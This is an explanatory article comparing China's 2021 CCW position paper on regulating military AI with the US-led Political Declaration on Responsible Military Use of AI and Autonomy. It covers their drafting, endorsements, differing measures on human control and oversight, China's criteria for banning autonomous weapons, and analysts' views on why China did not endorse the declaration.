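# The US Political Declaration on military AI and China's 2021 CCW position paper

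## What are the two documents, and where did each come from?

The Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence is a policy statement that China submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva on 13 December 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of guidelines that the United States launched in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty other states have endorsed the Political Declaration, but China has not. Neither document is legally binding.

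Both documents cover military AI in general, not only weapons. According to Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the American text covers weapons, tools that help commanders decide, intelligence processing, payroll, recruiting and promotion. Both men advise the US military, and Steene helped develop the declaration. They take AI to mean the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy to mean that a system operates without further human intervention after activation. China's paper defines neither term.

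### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

China submitted its paper to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which met in December 2021. The CCW is a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in November 2026, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The parties hold a review conference about every five years, where they can start new work or end existing work.

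States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. Informal meetings began in 2014, and the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law. Despite the group's name, its discussions are held between government delegations. They discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which most states would describe as weapons that, after activation, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have not formally agreed on that wording. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that delegations still disagreed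 in 2024 about how to describe the human role in targeting, which systems to include, and whether the definition should include the word "lethal".

Progress is slow largely because the parties decide by consensus, which lets a single state block a formal decision, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. At the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by vote. In November 2023 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to five with eight abstentions, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Russia voted against the resolution, and in Geneva its objection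 alone would have blocked the text.

Much of the GGE's discussion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. An AI system that labels a civilian as a fighter could lead its users to violate distinction. One that underestimates how many people are in a building could lead them to violate proportionality.

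Steene and Jenks point out that the fundamental principles of IHL are customary law and apply to every state, whatever treaties it has joined. The GGE has reached consensus that IHL applies to LAWS and that people remain responsible for decisions on their use, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count both among the group's settled principles in the next edition's chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. States disagree on whether existing law is enough.

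### Treaties, declarations and position papers

Governments negotiate a treaty, then sign and ratify it, and a party that breaks its rules violates international law. Some campaigners and governments want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the GGE and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as willing states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

A political declaration creates no legal duties. A government that endorses one and later ignores it risks embarrassment and irritated partners, but not a legal claim. According to Steene and Jenks, the US declaration neither changes an endorser's existing obligations nor adds new ones. A national position paper states one government's view, which that government can later change without consulting anyone.

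The choice between these forms is part of the dispute. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, a clear majority of states in the GGE want a binding instrument. The United States opposes one. American officials favour "responsible AI", their term for guardrails that reduce risk while armed forces keep developing the technology. Non-binding texts suit that aim because they leave militaries flexibility, and they also imply that existing law regulates AI adequately. The United States may have a domestic reason too, since Breaking Defense noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding restriction on military AI without Congress.

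### China's submission in December 2021

Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented the Position Paper on the opening day of the Sixth Review Conference. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quoted him as saying, "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems." He wanted rules to stop the technology from becoming a tool of war or hegemony. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, he described the paper as China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW.

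That second "first" depends on whether papers on autonomous weapons count. CCW parties had submitted such papers for years, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on LAWS. The Chinese paper also covered the strategic balance between major powers, military research and the spread of the technology, at a time when multilateral talks on military AI dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. Palayer and Bruun date the wider international discussion of AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis from 2023. If only papers with this broader scope count, China's claim is fair, at least within the CCW. China was not the first government to publish a policy on military AI, since the Pentagon had issued principles for all its uses of AI 22 months earlier.

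China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the English text the next day as the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper has a preamble, followed by eight paragraphs under the words "China calls for the following". These cover, in order, strategic security, military policy, law and ethics, technological security, research and development, risk management, rule-making, and international cooperation. Most of the sentences are about what "countries" need to do, including China.

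### From Pentagon policy to The Hague

The Political Declaration began as rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself. In 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which required weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon followed this with an AI strategy in 2018 and, in February 2020, adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO published very similar principles in October 2021. On 25 January 2023 the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, and three weeks later the State Department put forward the Declaration as an international text.

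The declaration resembles earlier Pentagon policy even in individual clauses. According to Steene and Jenks, the measure on unintended bias comes from the Pentagon's principle of equity, and the directive's senior-level reviews are an example of the oversight that another measure requires. Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before the forces field them. In *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, Vergun (2023) reports that the department's policy chief, Sasha Baker, said the declaration builds on a decade of American work on AI ethics and autonomy in weapons.

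The GGE talks in Geneva also contributed to the US declaration. In December 2021, eleven days before Li Song presented the Chinese paper, the US delegation had recommended a non-binding code of conduct on LAWS to the GGE. *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), issued on the day of the declaration's launch by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, traced the motivation for the declaration to the GGE meetings. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since the Pentagon had the content ready and years of deadlock in the GGE gave Washington a reason to look for supporters elsewhere.

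Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, launched the US declaration on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague and organised with South Korea. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, as quoted in Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023).

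Governments at the summit also agreed on a separate and much more general "call to action", which is easy to confuse with the American text. China and the United States both signed it. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports more than 60 signatory countries, while *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* gives a figure of 57 government representatives. At the summit, China advised working through the UN.

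### Collecting endorsements

At the end of October 2023, eight months after Jenkins's invitation, Washington had still not announced any endorsing states. Palayer and Bruun write that the limited support led it to revise the text. Vice President Kamala Harris announced a first group of endorsers in London on 1 November, the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit. On 13 November the State Department relaunched the revised declaration and named 45 endorsing states besides the United States in its statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

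More than thirty of the 45 endorsers were European. The others included Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), but no Latin American country. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) quotes Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, as saying that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects". That description fits Libya, but not most of the list. Later endorsers, including Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand, widened the range somewhat (DefenseScoop, *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’*, 2024).

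The endorsing states held their first plenary behind closed doors at the University of Maryland, College Park, on 19 and 20 March 2024. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, reports 161 participants from 60 countries. GovConExec's *US, 4 Other Countries to Lead Work on Global Military AI Guardrails* counts 46 of the countries as endorsers and 14 as observers. A State Department official told Breaking Defense beforehand that the aim was to keep states focused on the issue and to build "practical capacity".

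The delegates chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to lead a year of work, and planned three working groups. The assurance group would deal with testing, safeguards against error and people's ability to override a system. The accountability group would look at training and at documentation that personnel can audit. The oversight group would look at legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias. The states meant to reconvene in 2025.

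| Date | Endorsing states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 45, plus the United States | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51, including the United States | DefenseScoop |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin |
| 29 October 2024 | "almost 60" | DefenseScoop |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Palayer and Bruun |

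Other reports differ from these figures by one, but the trend is the same. In *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 31 nations at Harris's London announcement, and Breaking Defense counted 53 endorsers just before the plenary. About 22 states joined between the announcement and the plenary, less than five months later, and about four more joined in the rest of 2024. The last published total is 58. Bruun and colleagues discuss the declaration in the 2026 yearbook but give no newer total.

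### Nothing to sign, and a text built for signatures

In its paper, China urged other governments to work towards "a universal international regime" on military AI, but it set up no procedure for endorsing the paper and no meeting of supporters. The United States designed its declaration for other states to endorse. Endorsing states undertake to make their commitment public, release appropriate information about how they carry it out, continue to meet, and promote the measures to everyone else.

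Comparing the declaration's 58 endorsing states with the one state behind the Chinese paper is a poor measure of which government's views have more support, because nobody asked the 58 to endorse the Chinese paper. Nor does endorsing the declaration mean that a state now shares the American preference for non-binding rules. Austria, for example, endorsed the declaration and took on a leading role at the plenary, but it had also co-sponsored the 2018 proposal for treaty negotiations, and it introduced the General Assembly resolution of November 2023.

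The search for endorsers also affected the wording. Jenkins explained in November 2023 that the United States had removed a statement on human control over nuclear weapons so that it "did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse", Breaking Defense reported. China wrote the Position Paper alone and did not have to negotiate its wording with other states. In that respect, its closest American counterpart is the February 2023 version of the Declaration, which invited other states to endorse it but for eight months was also one government's view.

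## What does each document ask states to do?

China's Position Paper covers relations between major powers as well as weapons. The US Political Declaration is almost entirely about how a military builds, tests and supervises its own AI systems. The two texts make several of the same basic points about weapons and their operators, but otherwise mostly cover different subjects.

### The Position Paper's eight headings

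Under strategic security, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It warns of dangers including miscalculation, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance. Under military policies, China accepts that countries will build advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but says they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

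On law and ethics, China asks countries to ensure that new weapons comply with IHL, to reduce collateral casualties and to prevent misuse. It asks them to uphold "the common values of humanity" but also to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which leaves room for standards to differ between countries. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) mapped Chinese official, military and academic writing on the subject. They identify, as one of the defining principles of that writing, a preference for ethics rooted in national sovereignty rather than universal standards.

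China's position paper states its most direct limit on weapons under technological security: "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control". Countries must also try to ensure that people can suspend a system at any time, and should restrict the military use of AI data. Under research and development, China asks for self-restraint, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and training for operators. It also asks for accountability arrangements that hold a human ultimately responsible.

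The other three headings cover regulation and diplomacy. Under risk management, the paper asks countries to regulate military AI in tiers and categories, avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences, and reduce the risk of military AI spreading. Under rules-making, it asks governments to talk to each other, companies and researchers, and to work towards a universal regime. Under international cooperation, it asks developed countries to help developing countries strengthen their governance. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security", and it wants countries to remove barriers in science and technology, because AI has civilian as well as military uses.

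Most of these requests use "need to" or "should". China uses "must" only for human control, suspension and data security, and "shall never" only for starting wars and pursuing hegemony. Even the "must" on suspension is weak, because it only requires a country to make efforts. China does not define human control, absolute military advantage or premature use, so each government can decide for itself whether it complies.

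### The Political Declaration's measures and commitments

The U.S. State Department's November 2023 text lists ten measures, A to J, that states "should" take and six things that endorsing states "will" do. The first of the six is to implement the measures, so a state that endorses the declaration makes a political promise to follow these good practices. The February text had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced in full in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

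| Measure in November 2023 | Difference from February 2023 |
|---|---|
| A. Military organisations adopt and implement the principles | February also asked states to publish principles |
| B. States take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | The request about protecting civilians is new |
| C. Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | February covered "all" such systems |
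| D. States minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" became "proactive steps" |
| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | February added "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F. Defence personnel can understand and audit methods, data and documentation | February asked for auditability without naming auditors |
| G. Users and those who approve use learn a system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Automation bias is new |
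| H. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses | None |
| I. States test systems across their life cycle and check that self-learning systems stay safe | Monitoring became one example of how to check |
| J. States adopt safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system | February asked states to build that ability in |
| No equivalent | February asked for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
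| Now among the six commitments | February listed continued discussions as a measure |

According to Steene and Jenks, the Declaration says "minimise" because no military can eliminate unintended bias completely, and "unintended" because some bias is deliberate, as when promotion software favours people with language skills. They add that testing should be more rigorous when a failure could do more harm. Measure C covers development and deployment but not use, so it does not ask senior officials to supervise individual operations. Measures B, E and G cover use.

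Endorsing states also promise to support further efforts towards lawful use and to refine the measures or add new ones. They are to release information on implementation, but the Declaration sets no format or deadline for it.

### How the American text changed during 2023

The United States reduced the declaration's measures from twelve to ten by removing the nuclear measure and moving the one on continued discussions. The pledge to continue discussions is now the fourth commitment, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, writes that the revision abandoned it. The revision did remove a line that asked states to discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI.

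The nuclear measure had asked states to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On the eve of the launch, Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) called this one of the declaration's key aspects. Depp explains that it became the stumbling block Jenkins described because many signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimise them.

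Removing the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons from the declaration did not change American policy. As Depp notes, the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with Britain and France. The removal made more difference for other nuclear-armed states. Depp lists Israel among those with no statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and Israel was able to endorse the declaration later in 2024 without making one. The United States and China discussed the subject with each other that year.

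The cut in measure E is harder to explain. In the February version, personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The November version kept only the appropriate care. Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks give a reason, although Depp attributes most of the edits to haggling over individual words. Measure G still refers to "context-informed judgments", but it concerns how well people understand a system, not how much of the decision they should make themselves. The Pentagon directive may also change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report that draws on the Washington Post.

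Other edits strengthen the declaration in some places and weaken it in others. Depp regards measure F as stronger than before, because developers now have to make their methods transparent as well as auditable. But the new wording also limits the audience to a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not mean to give outsiders access. Measure J is weaker. The February version asked states to design systems that could detect unintended consequences and shut down, whereas the November version lists these abilities only as examples of appropriate safeguards. The revised preamble is broader on law. In February, the U.S. State Department wrote that the use of AI in armed conflict must accord with IHL, and in November it added that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

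### Where the two texts agree

Both governments accept that military AI must comply with IHL, that people remain accountable for it, that operators need training, and that militaries should be able to stop a system. Their requirements differ in scope. China's legal paragraph applies to "new weapons and their methods or means of warfare", while measure B of the US Declaration applies to every military AI capability. China asks for "necessary training for operators". The United States also wants training for the people who approve a system's use, and it specifically mentions the danger of automation bias, which Steene and Jenks describe as the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with its recommendations without thinking.

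China's wording on stopping weapons is stricter than that of the US declaration. It refers to suspension by a human, at any time and for any reason. Measure J of the US declaration applies to systems that show unintended behaviour, and it allows a machine to stop them. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could. Unlike China's sentence on suspension, Measure J also covers software that is not a weapon.

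The Position Paper uses the phrase "human control", which does not appear in the November declaration. The declaration's nearest equivalent is "a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander who authorises a mission arguably satisfies that wording even if nobody supervises each strike. The Position Paper seems to call for continuing control over the weapon, but it does not define the phrase, so it is hard to be sure. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese writing puts human control led by the Communist Party first. On that reading, the phrase covers political authority over the armed forces as well as an operator's authority over a machine.

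### What only one of them contains

Most of the requests that only China makes concern relations between states: restraint in seeking military advantage, limits on proliferation, a universal regime, help for developing countries and fewer barriers to technology. A defence ministry could not carry out most of these on its own. The closest American counterpart to the request on proliferation was a line about exports in the February version of the Political Declaration, but that line was later removed.

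The requests that appear only in the US Political Declaration mostly concern internal procedures. It asks states to have senior officials review high-consequence systems, have developers keep records that defence staff can audit, test systems throughout their life, and publish some information about what they have done. China's position paper asks countries to improve their "assessment, management and control of AI security", but it does not specify who should assess a system or when. The tiered regulation it proposes could in principle lead to a category similar to the American one for high-consequence applications, although the paper names no tiers.

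Neither text bans any weapon. Since the November revision, neither mentions nuclear weapons either.

### China's five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

China took up the question of a ban in August 2022, in a paper for the GGE, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" systems, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" systems, which they would regulate. An unacceptable system has five characteristics:

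1. Lethality: it carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

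China suggested a legal instrument against weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. A weapon lacking even one of them would not be banned. China left the list open to additions, but if a weapon had to meet those as well, each one would narrow the ban.

Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous, provided that they are always under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with IHL. Each country would choose its own measures for them. Some systems would fit neither category. One example is a missile that nobody can recall after launch, but that attacks only one type of target and does not learn. It falls outside the unacceptable category because it lacks the fourth and fifth characteristics, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

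The five criteria from 2022 match those China proposed in 2018. An analysis in Lawfare argued at the time that a ban on weapons that meet them could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising the development of others. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban while promoting a narrow view of what it would cover.

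Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, develops the criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that by requiring all five characteristics at once, China leaves out a wide range of emerging autonomous weapons, many of which it is developing. Those weapons could still violate IHL, for example by failing to distinguish civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when a weapon operates mostly on its own under what China calls "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks the Chinese position is, in practice, better suited to weapons that a person supervises than to weapons that need a person's approval for each target. He found the threshold unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

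The ban is this narrow largely because of the fourth and fifth criteria. A weapon that kills regardless of its target already violates the principle of distinction, so the ban would outlaw almost nothing that armed forces may lawfully use today. The fifth criterion, evolution, excludes nearly all other weapons from the ban. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects to definitions that require a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations, because they exclude most weapons that armies have now or will have soon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, describes the 2018 criteria as "technologically and logically implausible".

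China gives several reasons for a narrow definition. Because the underlying technology has civilian uses, a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. The CCW was also never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. China sees no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside the steps that lead to a strike, as in a reconnaissance drone, and argues that autonomy at some of those steps need not cause indiscriminate harm. General prohibitions could therefore weaken legitimate defence. China acknowledges that its tests for autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria.

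The point about agreement is somewhat persuasive in a forum that works by consensus. Together, the arguments support a ban limited to lethal weapons that would strike indiscriminately, but they do not justify exempting a weapon that nobody can stop just because it does not learn.

### Two worked examples

These two systems are illustrations. Neither government has ruled on such cases, so the judgements about them are based on the wording of the texts.

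The first is an attack drone that circles a set area for an hour, identifies armoured vehicles with an image-recognition model and dives on them. An operator watches the video and can abort the attack until impact. Armies already use comparable weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Turkey's Kargu and Russia's Lancet, which reportedly has AI-based targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine.

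The Position Paper probably permits the drone while the radio link works, because the operator can suspend it. If an enemy jams the link, the drone no longer meets the standard of suspension "at any time". Under the 2022 criteria, the drone has only one of the five characteristics, lethality. Without the abort function it would have three, but it would still attack only armoured vehicles and would not learn. It would therefore remain outside the ban, in the gap between unacceptable and acceptable weapons.

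An endorser of the Political Declaration would need to take steps to ensure that the drone's use is lawful, have senior officials oversee its development and deployment, define its uses and test it for them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An army that planned to use the drone in both places would have to test it in both. The endorser would also need safeguards against failure, but no measure requires it to keep an operator watching the video. Under the February text, there would at least have been a question of whether watching a screen amounts to an appropriate level of human judgment.

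The other system is a program that combines drone footage and intercepted calls to recommend buildings to strike. It doesn't fire weapons, and an officer approves or rejects each recommendation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include Project Maven in the United States and Lavender in Israel among real systems with targeting or decision-support uses.

The Position Paper covers military applications of AI in general, so its requests on regulation, accountability and data apply to the program. But its sentences on human control and suspension are about "relevant weapon systems", and it is debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as one. The 2022 criteria do not apply to the program, since China limits them to weapons platforms with a lethal payload.

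The declaration fits this case much better because it also covers tools that only support decisions. Under it, defence staff should be able to audit the program's data, developers should minimise unintended bias, and the officer's training should reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation and no maximum error rate for the software. An army could train its officers and keep good records but still give them only a few seconds to review each building.

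## Why did China not join, and how do arms-control analysts judge the two documents?

China does not appear to have given an official reason for staying out of the US Political Declaration. Its diplomats and military spokesmen have often discussed military AI since February 2023, but their main published statements do not mention the Declaration. On 30 November 2023, 17 days after the State Department named 45 endorsing states, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian set out China's position on military AI at a news conference. *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023) reports that he opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and offered to work with others on keeping weapons under human control. Jiang's account does not mention the Declaration.

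The closest China has come to giving an official reason is a sentence in a white paper on arms control that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025. In it, China rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" written by blocs of countries, and adds that they cannot replace universal norms or excuse sanctions. The sentence introduces a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. It names no document, so China could plausibly mean the Declaration or any of several other Western initiatives.

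The available explanations come from analysts, scholars and journalists. In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang reported the view that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. Other analysts point to the Declaration's origin in the United States, which was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time.

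### A preference for the United Nations

At the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, China's representative, Tan Jian, urged governments to work through the UN and to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". The quotation comes from *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

China has kept this position. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued that October, supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The Initiative mostly concerns civilian uses, and in its one sentence on military AI it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*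 (2025), a submission to the UN, repeats the main requests of the Position Paper and again calls on states to support the UN's role.

China has nevertheless accepted texts from outside the UN. It endorsed the REAIM Call to Action on the day Jenkins launched the Declaration, joining other signatories in a commitment to use military AI lawfully and "in a way that does not undermine international security, stability and accountability". Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, pointed out in C4ISRNET that China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That autumn, China abstained on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, although the resolution did little more than call the subject urgent and ask for more talks.

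China's preference for the UN seems genuine, but it isn't strict enough to explain by itself why China did not join the US declaration. In its 2025 submission, China also welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties", which need not be UN bodies.

China could have endorsed both the Call to Action and the Declaration in The Hague, but it endorsed only the Call to Action. Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network in early 2024, describe the Call to Action as nine actions based on dialogue and the exchange of good practice. The Declaration is more detailed and more demanding, and the United States, China's main rival, wrote it alone. Because the texts differ in all these ways, China's choice does not show which difference mattered to Beijing.

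### A coalition led by Washington

Javadi and Onderco argue that the Declaration was mainly meant to give Washington a coalition of like-minded states outside the UN, and that China was the underlying concern. They report that the launch surprised the summit's organisers. The Call to Action did not mention the Declaration, apparently in part to keep the support of states such as China. Javadi and Onderco also note that the United States had spent two years restricting China's access to the high-end chips used in AI, and that officials recruited endorsers through informal briefings in autumn 2023.

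These facts show that the United States was building support for its own text while trying to slow China's progress in the same technology, but they do not establish why it wrote the text. Javadi and Onderco base their account of the motive mainly on general statements of US policy towards China, such as the 2022 National Security Strategy, and on a stated aim of defining irresponsible behaviour. American officials described the purpose differently. Two weeks after the launch, the State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was a foundation for wider discussion alongside the GGE, where it looked forward to working with all delegations. According to CGTN, Jenkins told the summit that Washington was open to "any country that is interested in joining us".

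Explaining China's absence, though, requires knowing how Beijing saw the Declaration, and the evidence for that is better. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published while Washington was recruiting endorsers, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase closely matches Chinese complaints about chip controls.

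Zhu Rongsheng, a specialist at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Su Shi, an undergraduate at Chang'an University, had made a similar argument in March 2023, just after the summit. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su 2023), their Chinese-language report on trends in AI security governance, accuses the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to protect their lead and of building "small circles" that exclude China. Zhu and Su think Washington wanted to present itself as the model of "responsible AI" to gain prestige in international rule-making. They also object to a Pentagon official's complaint that China and Russia had not published procedures for keeping military AI safe, arguing that the United States was bound to write such policies sooner because it had more technology, management experience and combat use.

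Zhu and Su do not name the Declaration, so their report is evidence of an academic view of American policy, not of a government decision. The suspicion had some basis. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, notes that in 2020 the Pentagon set up an AI Partnership for Defense, which then defence secretary Mark Esper linked to countering China and Russia.

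The coalition explanation fits China's later decisions less well. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that in September 2024 China declined to back the blueprint from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. The blueprint was not an American initiative, so China's reluctance had some other cause as well.

### Keeping military options open

Chinese leaders believe AI could help them match or surpass American military power, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report says Xi Jinping has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to speed up its adoption of AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

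Marijan concludes in C4ISRNET that China will accept only non-binding texts on its own terms and will delay other outcomes until the terms suit its ambition for "military AI supremacy". China's signatures are consistent with the first claim. For the second, Marijan infers a motive from an abstention, but China could also have abstained because it objected to the wording or preferred to keep the subject in the CCW.

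Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered a similar explanation for why China did not sign a different text, the declaration from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. The United States did not sign it either. According to a summary of his article in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin thought the principles were vague and could entrench Western dominance, but he also wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. He was not speaking for the government.

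A wish to preserve military freedom is a weak explanation for China's decision to stay out of the US Declaration, because a non-binding text that bans no weapon restricts a military very little. The United States itself endorsed the Declaration while expanding its use of military AI. The larger drawback for Beijing was probably political. Endorsing states promise to promote the measures internationally, so China would have been promoting a rival's rules after proposing its own.

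None of the three explanations fits the whole record. The most convincing reason for China's refusal to join the Declaration is that the United States sponsored it during a dispute over chips. China's wish for freedom of action helps explain why it has been generally cautious about more detailed texts. Beijing has not stated its reasons, so this is a judgement about what is likely.

### Assessments of the American text

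On the day of the launch, the Arms Control Association called the Declaration a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks. Michael Klare, a senior fellow, found the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but pointed out that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Shannon Bugos, a policy analyst, noted that the United States and other technologically advanced military powers had resisted negotiations on a binding instrument, while states including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had proposed them. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, urged Washington to support starting negotiations in the CCW.

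Klare's point follows directly from the text, and the November 2023 revision did not change it. It is less clear whether the Declaration made a treaty less likely. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thought it did, calling the Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" efforts towards one, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. But the United States opposed a treaty before it wrote the Declaration, and several endorsers, including Austria, still supported one afterwards.

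CGTN reported that Human Rights Watch asked the United States to define "appropriate" in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to begin negotiating binding law instead. The United States later deleted the phrase without defining it. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, called the Declaration a missed opportunity for leadership. She was just as critical of the Call to Action, which China did endorse, because she thought it let states develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'".

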